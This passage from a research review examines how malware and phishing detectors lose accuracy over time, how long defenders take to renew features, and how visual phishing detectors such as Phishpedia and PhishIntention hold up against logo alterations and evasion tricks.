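Some defenders instead add a drift detector, a second model that flags items unlike the training data and sends them to an analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier together with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent (the program, not the collection of apps). The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and applied the same change to every malicious file. A file succeeded only if the classifier labeled it benign and the drift detector did not rank it among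 the 500 most unusual files.

Against the classifier alone, larger changes worked better, with success on Windows malware rising from about 78% for the smallest changes to 100% for the largest. With CADE in place, larger changes could reduce success because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. This didn't happen with Transcendent, which measures how far a file is from the boundary between malicious and benign. A heavily disguised file can be far from that boundary and so look like a typical harmless program.

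Yang, Lie and Papernot edited feature values rather than building altered programs, although on Windows they changed only the 17 of 2,381 features that an attacker could alter without breaking a file. Their results suggest that a drift detector can catch some clumsy evasion. But its warning means only that a file is unusual, and a new malware family can be unusual even if its author didn't try to evade detection.

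### How much of the decline is adaptation?

These studies cannshow how much of the decline came from adaptation, but the date-ordered tests show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy without anyone targeting it. Malware authors had little reason to study Drebin, but its AUT fell from 0.72 in 2015 to 0.39 in 2017. Some of them were probably trying to evade commercial antivirus programs, and if those programs measured similar features, the same changes would have lowered Drebin's accuracy too.

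Researchers may miss some adaptation because of how they label apps. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it, as malicious if at least four did, and excluded the rest. Malware that evaded every antivirus program would therefore count as harmless. They reduced this problem by using apps old enough for antivirus programs to have caught up, but malware that nobody ever discovered would still be labeled harmless.

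REPLICANT provides some indirect evidence that most of the drift between 2021 and 2024 did not come from malware authors adding harmless code to fool detectors like these. If it had, training on such attacks should have slowed the decline considerably, but the average AUT rose by only 0.03. Malware authors may still have adapted in other ways, such as hiding or removing suspicious code, and McFadden and colleagues themselves thought that drift in malware comes partly from attempts to avoid detection.

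Measuring the effect of adaptation directly would require two detectors that are equally accurate at first but use different features, with one protecting real users and the other kept private. If the detector in use lost accuracy faster, and the result held when the two swapped roles, the extra loss would be a reasonable estimate of how much adaptation reduces accuracy.

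## How much time and labour does it take to renew a feature set?

Retraining on the old features can restore much of a detector's accuracy, but defenders need new features once the old ones no longer separate malicious items from benign ones. The case against hand-engineered features depends on the assumption that defenders take longer to find a new feature than attackers take to defeat it. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, for example, described "a significant lag" but didn't measure it.

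Suppose phishers stop using the kind of form that the toy detector looks for. Before it can catch their new pages, somebody has to:

1. notice that it is missing them
2. collect examples and label them, along with honest pages for comparison
3. find a property that separates the two, and write code to measure it
4. check how many honest pages the new feature would flag
5. retrain the detector, or reset its points
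6. deploy the new version.

Facebook, Twitter and Google have published figures for some of these steps, but not for how long an engineer takes to think of a good feature.

### Four phases of an attack

Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described the system that protected Facebook from spam, phishing and fake accounts, which then checked 25 billion actions a day. They divided the contest with attackers into four phases:

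- **Attack:** nobody has detected the attack yet.
- **Detect:** the defenders know about it but are still preparing a response.
- **Defence:** the response works, and the attackers haven't noticed.
- **Mutate:** the attackers have noticed and are looking for a way around it.

Attackers succeed in the first two phases and fail in the last two, so defenders gain by responding sooner or by making each response last longer. To prolong the defence phase, Facebook let a suspected phishing account see its own messages but hid them from the intended victims. To prolong the mutate phase, it favoured features that are hard for attackers to change. When phishers disguised their wording with punctuation and images, Facebook turned to users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from. The phishers then had to send their messages through hijacked computers and proxies.

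A simple illustration shows how the two kinds of gain compare. Suppose attackers defeat a feature after *a* days (defence and mutate), and defenders then need *d* days to replace it (attack and detect). If this cycle repeats, a feature is working for a/(a + d) of the time:

| Days until attackers defeat the feature (a) | Days until defenders replace it (d) | Share of time protected |
|---|---|---|
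| 3 | 30 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 365 | 30 | 92% |

Only the ratio of a feature's useful life to the time needed to replace it matters, so making a feature last ten times as long helps as much as replacing it ten times as fast.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. Features usually weaken gradually, and many attackers never adapt. A defender can also prepare the next feature before the current one fails, or use several at once. If two features each work 9% of the time and fail independently, a detector that needs only one of them to flag a page works about 17% of the time.

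The real value of *a* varies widely. In Facebook's *My first year fighting spam*, an engineer recalled that attackers reacted to new protections "sometimes within hours". But the engineer also described a scam, first seen in May 2011, that tricked people into pasting malicious code into their own browsers. Facebook did not see attackers move from it to malicious browser extensions until months later.

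### Noticing the attack

Stein and colleagues published the timeline of a phishing attack that spread through hijacked Facebook accounts. The attack grew exponentially within a couple of hours, and the system detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately. They argued that speed can matter more than accuracy in such cases. In their example, a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

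Noticing attacks also takes staff. According to SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw Facebook's system. The Facebook engineer wrote that attacks usually began on Friday nights, so the response team was always on call.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured the timing of phishing on a much larger scale, using a year of records from a major financial company that covered 4.8 million victims who visited phishing pages. These visits left traces in the company's records because many phishing pages load images from the real company's website or send victims there afterwards.

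The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it after 9 hours, and browser warnings took another 7 hours to reach their peak. About 38% of the victims' visits came after detection.

A feature that takes two days to build would therefore come too late for the average attack, and would help only if later attacks used the same trick. But the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some of them stayed online for up to nine months. Even a slow response could protect many people from attacks like these.

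The 9-hour delay doesn't show that detectors lacked the right features, because it could have causes that a new feature alone would not fix. Many phishing sites show harmless content to automated visitors, so a detector may never see the page that victims see. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh pointed out that security companies also have so many addresses to check that a page they could recognise may still be waiting to be checked.

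### Coding and deploying a feature

At first, Facebook's engineers wrote each feature into the detector's code. Every new feature had to go through code review and testing before they could send it to thousands of machines. Stein and colleagues said this slowed their response, but did not say by how much.

Many features were combinations of a smaller set of basic ones, so the engineers built FXL, a language for defining new combinations. For example, an engineer could write a one-line formula for the number of pages that a message's sender and recipient both like, and load it without restarting anything. Simple counts then updated within 15 milliseconds and more complex features within 10 seconds, while features that needed a whole day's data took up to a day.

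Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) describes a similar system that let engineers react in minutes, whereas changing, testing and deploying code had taken "hours or days". Edits to existing rules went live in seconds. One of Twitter's main measures of spam fell by 40% after the launch. Faster updates may not account for the whole drop, because BotMaker also let Twitter block spam before it appeared on the site.

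Google's experts could also write a rule against a new kind of malicious advertisement within minutes of discovering it. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) reports that these rules were surprisingly precise. But they accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact, and Google automatically removed any that stopped working. Most of the protection came from models that Google retrained frequently.

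By 2014, then, coding and deployment were no longer a serious bottleneck at these companies, at least for features built from data they already collected. A feature that needs new data would take longer. If the toy detector didn't already look up domain registration dates, a language like FXL couldn't calculate a domain's age until someone connected it to a source of those dates. Smaller companies may also lack the engineers to build such a system.

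### Labels and false alarms

Labelling is harder to speed up. Google tried cheap crowd-sourced workers, but their labels weren't good enough, so it relied on specially trained experts. A more senior group of experts then relabelled a sample to check the first group's work.

Sculley and colleagues often needed only a few dozen labels to build a model for a new type of bad advertisement, and training took minutes even on large datasets. But the experts who supplied the labels also had to judge difficult cases, look for new trends and measure how well the whole system worked. A better method of choosing which advertisements they reviewed increased their effective impact by 50%. Even so, a conference summary by @Scale reported that Google's advertiser-fraud analysts had more work than time, and that Google ranked their cases by how much money was at stake.

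Checking for false alarms also takes labelled pages. A detector at the industry's usual limit of 1 false alarm per 1,000 legitimate pages would produce only about ten in a test on 10,000. Google tested every retrained model on data it had held back from training and didn't deploy models that failed.

Facebook could also check a rule after deploying it, by not acting on its classifications for a small group of users. If the rule classed certain friend requests as unwanted, for instance, Facebook could see whether those users rejected them. This avoids a long wait before deployment, but false alarms affect real users in the meantime.

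### Active learning

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by asking experts to label only the items likely to improve the detector most, usually those whose classification is least certain. The toy detector's designer, for example, would learn more from labelling pages that score 4 or 5 than from labelling pages that score 0 or 10.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested this on apps from 2012 to 2018, using Drebin's hand-engineered features. They trained a detector on the 2012 apps. Each month they selected a fixed number of new apps for labelling, retrained the detector and tested it on the next month's apps.

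Without updates, the detector missed an average of 38% of malware. With 200 labels a month (about 4% of the apps in a typical month of 2014), the best earlier method missed 14%, with a false positive rate of 0.86%. Chen and colleagues' method missed 9%, with a false positive rate of 0.48%.

Their method trains a model to place apps from the same malware family close together, other malware a little further away, and harmless apps much further away. The model labels each new app and calculates how badly that label fits the app's distance from known apps. Analysts then label the apps with the worst fit. With 50 analyst labels a month, this method achieved about the same F1 score, 0.89, as an ordinary neural network with 400.

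Newer malware was harder to keep up with. On apps from July 2020 to the end of 2021, the method missed 28% of malware whether it was given 50 or 200 labels a month, and 21% when it was given 400.

Chen and colleagues took the labels for their experiment from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, rather than from analysts. The results therefore show how many labels the detector needed, but not how long people would take to produce them. The verdicts came from long after most of the apps had appeared, so an analyst looking at a new app would have had less evidence and might have made more mistakes.

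McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, compared labelling budgets for a detector that learned from rewards for correct decisions. They trained it on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from the next two years, using two sets of hand-engineered features. One was Drebin's, cut to the 10,000 most informative features, and the other was Ramda, a list of 379. The area under time (AUT) was:

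| Labels per month | Drebin features | Ramda features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

With Drebin's features, the first 50 labels a month raised the AUT by 0.11, and the next 350 raised it by only 0.05. With Ramda's features, 400 labels a month still gave a lower AUT than Drebin's features with none, so more labels can't always make up for features that leave out useful information. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between the feature sets is large.

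McFadden and colleagues also cited a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day. At that rate, 50 labels take less than a day and 400 take five days, which seems manageable each month. By another estimate, developers submitted up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play, which is too many for such a company to review.

### What learned features save

If a detector learns its features, nobody has to think of each property and write code to measure it. People still have to notice new attacks, label examples, check for false alarms and retrain the detector.

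Some coding usually remains as well. PhishLang learns from a page's source code, but two researchers first inspected 500 phishing pages to decide which parts of the code to give the model. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then tested it against 16 kinds of evasion and had to develop six patches. Some changed the program that extracts the code, and others retrained the model on altered pages. Detectors that compare pages with known brands also need someone to keep the brand list up to date.

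Learned features can make the first response to a new threat faster. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a model that sorts Windows malware into families and can add a new family from a few labelled samples without full retraining. Its average F1 score on new families was 0.85 after this quick update and 0.94 after full retraining, so the update was useful but didn't replace retraining.

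Defenders can also retrain less often. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained malware classifiers only when new files looked statistically different from earlier ones. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate than those retrained at regular intervals, and needed far fewer retrainings. The drift check needs no labels, so the timing of retraining can be automated, but the retraining itself still needs labelled files.

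### Detection rules written by AI

Language models can now help design hand-engineered features. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) tests ADÉ, an AI agent that writes rules for the email security company Sublime Security. ADÉ looks for suspicious properties in one malicious email, writes a rule, tests it on past emails and revises it. A human reviewer then decides whether to approve the rule.

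To compare ADÉ with human experts, Bertiger and colleagues removed one human-written rule at a time from its knowledge base. They then gave it an email which that rule would have caught. They reported results for 11 rules on about 45,000 emails:

| | Human rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 3,345 | 740 |
| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 98% | 98% |

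ADÉ's rules raised fewer false alarms only because they flagged far fewer emails. The comparison put ADÉ at a disadvantage, since the human experts had designed their rules from many examples and ADÉ was given only one. Each of its rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 in model fees, not counting the reviewer's time.

Bertiger and colleagues also scored the rules for brittleness, from 0 to 100, and both sets averaged about 69. The score penalises rules that look for exact matches, such as a particular domain, and rewards rules that use signals such as a sender's reputation. Nobody tried to evade the rules, so the score is only a rough guide to how long a rule would stay effective.

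*GRIDAI* (2025) describes a research system for detecting attacks on websites, in which AI agents can repair existing rules as well as write new ones. That could help when attackers slightly change a known attack. But in March 2026, *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, said that earlier systems, including ADÉ, focused on writing or evaluating individual rules and not on the whole process. It is therefore still unclear how much time such agents save in daily use, though today's models are much more capable than those of 2025.

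AI also helps attackers, so faster rule-writing won't necessarily improve protection. Suppose attackers defeat a feature in 3 days, and defenders need half a day to write a replacement and half a day to review it, so they are protected 75% of the time. If AI makes both the attackers and the rule-writing ten times as fast, but people still take half a day to review each rule, defenders are protected only 35% of the time. They would have to make review ten times as fast too to get back to 75%.

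## Why would learned visual features resist phishers better?

Defenders rarely have to replace a feature that attackers can't change without ruining the attack. Appearance should be one of these conserved features, like the script in a malicious PDF, because a phisher can rewrite a page's code freely but still needs visitors to mistake the page for a bank's.

Detectors once treated the lack of an encrypted connection as a sign of phishing, but by the third quarter of 2019 more than two-thirds of phishing sites used encryption. Phishers could add it without making their fake pages any less convincing. *VisualPhishNet* (Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz, 2019) contrasts this failed feature with a page's resemblance to the site it imitates, which phishers have a strong incentive to keep. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore expected detectors that look for resemblance to be "less prone to an arms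 race". An older browser tool, *GoldPhish* (Dunlop, Groat and Shelly, 2010), relied on the same idea. It read the text in a page's logo, searched Google for it and compared the top results with the page's own domain.

### What a change of appearance costs

Abdelnabi and colleagues showed people screenshots of real phishing pages and asked whether they looked trustworthy. On average, 65% of participants trusted the pages that resembled their targets fairly closely, but only 3% trusted the poor imitations. If the fake bank page is worth 10 to the phisher when 65% of visitors trust it, it is worth about 0.5 when 3% do. Losing the resemblance would leave the phisher about 9.5 worse off, compared with 4 for changing the URL, the form and the links together.

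This is probably the best evidence for visual features, but the study compared two extremes. A phisher only has to change a page enough to get past the detector, and that may put off far fewer visitors than a poor imitation does. The poor imitations in the study were also real phishing pages, so some phishers do put up pages that hardly anyone trusts.

Liu and colleagues tested the other half of the argument, that changes to the code don't affect a visual detector. They disguised the code of login forms without changing how the pages looked. The accuracy of XDriver, a tool that finds login forms from a page's code, fell from 75% to 59%. PhishIntention's classifier, which uses the screenshot, stayed at 95%, as expected given that the pixels were the same. PhishIntention also uses code to help find links that lead to a login page, and its accuracy at that task fell from 93% to 73%.

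### Early visual matching

The first visual detectors used hand-engineered features. In *EMD based Visual Similarity for Detection of Phishing Webpages*, Fu, Liu and Deng shrank each page to a low-resolution picture and recorded its colours and their positions. They then calculated the earth mover's distance (EMD) between two pages, which is the least work needed to rearrange one picture's colours into the other's. For example, if a blue banner fills 30% of both pages but sits 10 pixels lower on one of them, moving it takes 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of work.

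Zhao, Masood and Seneviratne (2020) report in *A Review of Computer Vision Methods in Network Security* that this method caught eight of nine phishing pages and raised 73 false alarms on 10,272 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 0.7%. Nine phishing pages are too few to establish a detection rate. The method also confuses different companies' pages that have similar colours in similar places, and it can miss a fake whose layout differs from the original.

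Other systems looked for a logo instead of comparing whole pages. PhishZoo used SIFT to find distinctive points in a stored logo, then counted how many of them it could match in a screenshot. If a logo has 50 points and the cut-off is 40%, any 20 matches count as finding the logo, even if they are scattered across unrelated text. Zhao and colleagues report that PhishZoo's image matching was 83% accurate on its own, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. PhishZoo could miss a logo that a phisher had cropped or rotated, and it took 7 to 17 seconds per page.

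*Handcrafting visual features of emails or landing pages to detect phishing* (Sengupta and Eranti, 2018) proposes comparing emails and pages by earth mover's distance, and argues that recognising near-copies makes a filter resilient.

### How VisualPhishNet learns resemblance

VisualPhishNet uses a neural network to turn each screenshot into a list of 512 numbers. Two pages from the same website should get similar lists, even if their layouts differ. To train the network, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave it three screenshots at a time, called a triplet, and calculated a penalty, or loss:

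loss = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

- **a**, the anchor, is any screenshot, such as a page from PayPal's website.
- **p**, the positive, is another page from the same website.
- **n**, the negative, is a page from a different website, such as AT&T's.
- **d** is the squared distance between two screenshots' lists of numbers.
- **m** is the margin by which the negative must be further from the anchor than the positive is. Abdelnabi and colleagues set it at 2.2.

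Suppose the two PayPal pages are 3 apart and the AT&T page is 4 from the anchor. The PayPal pages are closer together, but only by 1, so the loss is 3 − 4 + 2.2 = 1.2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the distances become 1.5 and 4.5, the sum is −0.8, so the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer changes the network.

Many random triplets have little or no loss, so the network learns very little from them. In a second stage of training, Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore searched for difficult cases, where the network placed pages from the same website far apart or pages from different websites close together.

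When someone visits a page, VisualPhishNet first checks whether its domain is on the trusted list. If not, it finds the stored screenshot closest to the page and flags the page if the distance is below a threshold. The list held 9,363 screenshots from 155 websites. The screenshots covered different parts of each website, so the detector could recognise a fake page that wasn't an exact copy of a real one.

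Abdelnabi and colleagues collected 1,195 phishing pages, used 40% of them in training, and tested the detector on the rest, along with 683 legitimate pages from other websites. It matched 81% of the phishing pages to the right brand. At one threshold, it detected about 93% of phishing with a false positive rate of about 4%, which is 40 times the industry's usual limit. Without retraining, it also matched 93% of 955 newer phishing pages to the right brand. These pages resembled their targets more closely, so the higher figure doesn't show that the detector improved with time.

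### How Phishpedia finds a logo

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, returned to logos, but used neural networks to find and compare them. Their detector works in three steps:

1. One network draws boxes around possible logos in a screenshot and picks the one it is most confident about.
2. A second network turns that logo into 2,048 numbers and compares them with the numbers for each stored logo.
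3. If a stored logo is similar enough, the detector checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand. If it doesn't, the detector flags the page.

When they trained the second network on triplets, it confused different brands because it was forced to treat all of a brand's logos as similar, and a brand like Adobe has several that look nothing alike. They instead trained it to name the brands in a large collection of logos, then removed the naming step and kept the numbers it had learned to compute. This raised the detection rate from 79% to 89% and the share of warnings that were correct from 89% to 99%.

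In the main test, Lin and colleagues gave Phishpedia a list of 181 brands and ran it on 29,496 phishing pages from a six-month period and 29,951 pages from popular legitimate websites. It detected 87.1% of the phishing pages, and 98.2% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply about 470 false alarms, or a false positive rate of 1.6%. PhishZoo detected 82% on the same pages, but only 69% of its warnings were correct.

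### Why PhishIntention looks for a password request

Many legitimate pages display another company's logo. If the bakery's website has a large Facebook icon and no clear logo of its own, Phishpedia may classify the page as an imitation of Facebook. Liu and colleagues collected 3,049 legitimate pages with links, login buttons or advertisements from well-known companies, and Phishpedia flagged 45.5% of them.

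PhishIntention also checks for a second property that most phishing pages need, a request for credentials such as a password. It first maps the page's logo, input boxes, buttons and other visible parts. It then compares the logo with its stored ones, taking account of the shapes of the letters because Phishpedia had confused companies whose names were written in a similar style. If the logo matches a brand that doesn't own the domain, another network uses the screenshot and the map to determine whether the page asks for credentials. If the page doesn't, PhishIntention clicks up to three buttons likely to lead to such a request and checks the pages they open. It raises an alarm only if it finds a request for credentials.

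PhishIntention flagged 5.1% of the misleading legitimate pages. In a more ordinary test with 277 brands, 25,403 phishing pages and as many legitimate ones, it detected about 90% of the phishing pages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the industry's usual limit. Phishpedia detected less than half as many at that rate. However, Liu and colleagues left out phishing pages that did not ask for credentials directly, which made up about 14% of the collection they drew from.

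In a two-month test on websites that had just obtained security certificates, PhishIntention found 1,942 real phishing pages and raised 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 and raised 1,033.

### Is it the learning, the images or the list?

Detectors that lack one or two of these three help separate their effects. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting phishing at the browser level* (2008) describes a filter that used a list but no images. It compared a page's text with the text of 101 stored pages and detected 99.8% of 10,000 forgeries of those pages. Most of the 20 it missed consisted of screenshots of the real page, with too little text to compare. A list can therefore work well without vision, though phishers can defeat text matching by replacing text with pictures.

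Learned features matched pages to brands more accurately than hand-engineered ones. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran older methods on their own screenshots, the best hand-engineered method, which described the outlines in each image, matched only 28% of phishing pages to the right brand. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs matched 51%, and VisualPhishNet matched 81%. When Lin and colleagues replaced Phishpedia's learned logo comparison with a perceptual hash, the kind of fixed formula that PhishSnap uses, the share of correct warnings fell from 99% to 59%.

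The trials on newly certified websites compared a wider range of detectors. The researchers checked the 1,000 warnings about which each detector was most confident, and counted how many were real phishing pages:

| Detector | Learned features | Images | Brand list | Real phishing, Lin and colleagues (2020 trial) | Real phishing, Liu and colleagues (2021 trial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackModel | No | No | No | 9 | Not tested |
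| URLNet | Yes | No | No | 13 | Not tested |
| EMD | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 30 |
| PhishZoo | No | Yes | Yes | 8 | 13 |
| VisualPhishNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | 15 |
| Phishpedia | Yes | Yes | Yes | 939 | 686 |
| PhishIntention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | 938 |

VisualPhishNet had all three supposed advantages and still did about as badly as the older detectors. It compares whole pages, and login pages from different companies often look alike. Phishpedia and PhishIntention did far better because they look for a logo. Training taught the networks to recognise a logo or a password form, but the designers chose these features by thinking about what a phishing page needs. This is close to the advice in *Know Your Phish* to define features manually and for good reasons.

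The table mostly measures false alarms, since real phishing is rare among new websites. StackModel, which uses hand-engineered features of a page's address and code, treated short pages as suspicious because the phishing pages in its training data tended to be short. Phishers had no particular reason to evade any of these research systems, so the trials don't show which features would last longest if phishers tried to evade them.

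Learned features and reference lists may still make a detector easier to maintain. Phishpedia's training data contained no phishing pages, so that data doesn't go out of date when phishers adopt a new kit. VisualPhishNet depended more on phishing examples. When Abdelnabi and colleagues halved the share of phishing examples used in training, the proportion of correct matches fell from 81% to 74%.

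Adding a brand to Phishpedia requires only the brand's logos and domains. An ordinary classifier would need retraining, and until then it would assign the new logo to one of the brands it was trained on. Lin and colleagues trained a version of Phishpedia on 130 brands, then added 51 more to its reference list without retraining. It recognised 87% of the 7,411 phishing pages that imitated the new brands, about the same as its detection rate in the main test.

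### What the argument assumes

Appearance is a conserved feature only if visitors notice a change at least as readily as the detector does. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested what people notice in two studies with 470 participants, reported in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Both groups saw legitimate pages, but one also saw ordinary phishing pages and the other saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

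Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 85% of those with added typing errors, but only 50–56% of those with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password. Just three of the 89 comments on the pages with a new background mentioned it. These pages had evaded a detector that reads HTML, so they may not have evaded a visual one. But the results show that people can overlook a change that covers much of the screen.

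The same study included real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's visual detector, some of them with blurry logos or patterned backgrounds. These fooled participants 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing pages, a drop of about a quarter. If the fake bank page loses the same share of its victims, its value falls from 10 to about 7.5. Changing its appearance then loses the phisher about 2.5 rather than 9.5, which a phisher who would otherwise be caught would readily accept. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of pages differed in other ways. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people who aren't expecting it would probably notice less.

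The detector must also receive the same page as the visitor. Some phishing sites show automated visitors a harmless page, so Lin's and Liu's teams visited each address from several network locations. Other sites hide the login form behind a CAPTCHA, which PhishIntention can't get past. Running the detector on the visitor's computer would avoid much of this problem. VisualPhishNet took about a second per page on an ordinary laptop, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suggested checking a page only when the visitor tries to submit information.

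Finally, the list must include the brand and its current logo. Lin and colleagues found that the 100 most imitated brands accounted for 95.8% of their phishing pages, which suggests that a short list is enough. But Phishpedia's list of 181 brands covered 99.1% of the phishing pages in its test because they chose the brands from the same collection. Virus Bulletin's filter detected nearly every forgery of its stored pages, but caught only 42.8% of the phishing reported to a public database over ten days, because many of those pages imitated other brands.

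Logos also change. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that seven visual detectors all scored below their original results on newer phishing pages. Adding about 100 logos to a list of about 3,000 raised Phishpedia's detection rate for listed brands from 74% to 88%. Keeping the list current is easier than inventing a new feature, but phishers can also switch to brands that aren't on it. A small bank has fewer customers to deceive, so each batch of emails would probably earn less, but a phisher might accept that if detectors blocked the pages imitating large banks.

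## How well do visual phishing detectors withstand attack?

If appearance is a conserved feature, phishers can't alter a page enough to evade a visual detector without losing victims. Testing this requires measuring both whether the detector still flags an altered page and whether people still trust that same page, but most studies measure only detection.

### Seven detectors on the same pages

Ji and colleagues ran the largest comparison. For 25 months from July 2021, they collected phishing pages reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. They grouped similar screenshots and kept at most 1,000 pages per group, so that a few huge campaigns wouldn't dominate. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. Of these pages, 312,355 imitated the 110 brands on the detectors' lists.

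Ji and colleagues gave all the detectors the same brand information. The old list covered 277 brands, and the extended list added newer logos for those brands. Besides the detectors described earlier, they tested Involution, a general image-recognition network that they used to compare logos. They measured false positives on 2,500 snapshots of 100 popular websites.

| Detector | Features | Detected, listed brands, old list | Detected, listed brands, extended list | Detected, all brands, extended list | False positive rate |
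|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Learned, logo | 66% | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Learned, logo | 74% | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| Involution | Learned, logo | 81% | 85% | 67% | 4% |
| VisualPhishNet | Learned, whole page | 39% | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| PhishZoo | Hand-engineered, logo | 77% | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| EMD | Hand-engineered, whole page | 31% | 31% | 30% | 26% |

PhishZoo had the highest detection rate across all brands, but it flagged legitimate pages more often than phishing pages. When it flagged an imitation of a listed brand, it identified the right brand only 33% of the time, compared with 97% for Phishpedia. PhishZoo also took 16 minutes per page.

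CANTINA's measure is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. By this measure, on listed brands with the extended list, Involution scores 81 points, Phishpedia 72, PhishIntention 66, VisualPhishNet 27, EMD 5 and PhishZoo −8. All the learned detectors beat the hand-engineered ones, but looking for a logo instead of comparing whole pages helped only the detectors that had learned to recognise logos.

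The seventh detector, DynaPhish, builds on PhishIntention and searches Google for logos that aren't on its list. The searches made it impractical to run on every page, so Ji and colleagues tested it on 4,190 pages, one from each group. It raised no false alarms on the legitimate snapshots but detected only 22% of the phishing pages, compared with 49% for PhishIntention. A filter that checks the titles of search results for forbidden words had ruled out 44% of the pages.

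These figures combine all 25 months, so they show which detectors were more accurate but not which would stay accurate longest. With the extended list, Phishpedia did as well as its developers had reported, so its shortfall with the old list seems to have come mostly from missing logos rather than from the learned features. This is only limited evidence about how the features age, because Ji and colleagues retrained the detectors for the comparison.

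More logos didn't help PhishIntention, which also requires a page to ask for credentials, because more than half of the 4,190 sampled pages didn't ask for any. The same requirement helps explain why PhishIntention raised no false alarms on 100 popular websites, though these are an easier test than its developers' collection of misleading legitimate pages.

Later data suggests that a fixed list of brands quickly becomes inadequate. In *I can't recognize (yet)* (2026), Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested the released version of PhishIntention on 991 phishing pages they had gathered in May 2025, and it detected 125 (13%). The rest imitated brands that weren't on the list or were too recent for it to recognise.

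### What the missed pages looked like

Ji and colleagues then looked at 6,000 phishing pages that the detectors had missed, 1,000 from each of six detectors. Every page imitated a listed brand, so gaps in the brand list don't explain the misses.

In 26% of Phishpedia's misses, the detector failed to match a logo that looked much like one on the list. Unmatched logos of this kind made up 45% of PhishIntention's misses. Of Phishpedia's other misses, 19% of the total had an out-of-date logo, 16% had a changed background behind the logo, 9% had no logo, and 6% had a logo in different colours. Text added to the page accounted for 15% of Involution's misses.

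Ji and colleagues describe these as evasion strategies, but some could easily be accidental. A phisher using an old kit will display an old logo even if they don't know Phishpedia exists. The review also covered only pages that Phishpedia missed. If outdated logos were just as common on the pages it caught, they wouldn't explain the misses.

Most of the logos that looked right had similarity scores somewhat below the detector's threshold. Of the 206 that Phishpedia scored, 190 were between 0.6 and its threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be tuning logos to stay below the threshold. They may be, but any imperfect detector would produce the same pattern without tuning, because a missed logo must score below the threshold and one that resembles the original will seldom score far below it.

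*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for deliberate evasion in the records of a commercial detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, which compare logos, whole pages and login forms. It sends a page to a human analyst when its classification is uncertain. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its classification was uncertain for 9,174 that involved the 40 most imitated domains.

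Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these screenshots to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector, or roughly 2%. The detector was uncertain about the rest because of ordinary differences from its training data, such as a company's new logo.

The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used more than one:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
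| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, as the specks in image spam did. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real phishers rely on low-effort guesses and probably don't compute perturbations, though they couldn't rule this out. Their evidence is weaker on this point because a well-computed perturbation would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never reach an analyst.

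Even so, this is some of the best evidence that phishers adapt to visual detectors. A blurred logo makes a page less convincing and has no obvious purpose except to evade detection software, although a badly made kit could also contain one. But the sample can't show how often such pages got through, because the detector had flagged every page in it as unusual.

### Altered logos

To find out which changes matter most, Ji and colleagues took genuine pages from the 110 brands, altered only the logo, and paired each page with look-alike domains. Phishpedia and PhishIntention detected these shares:

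| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| Rotated | 66% | 23% |
| Combined with another logo | 59% | 18% |
| Replaced by another logo | 46% | 18% |
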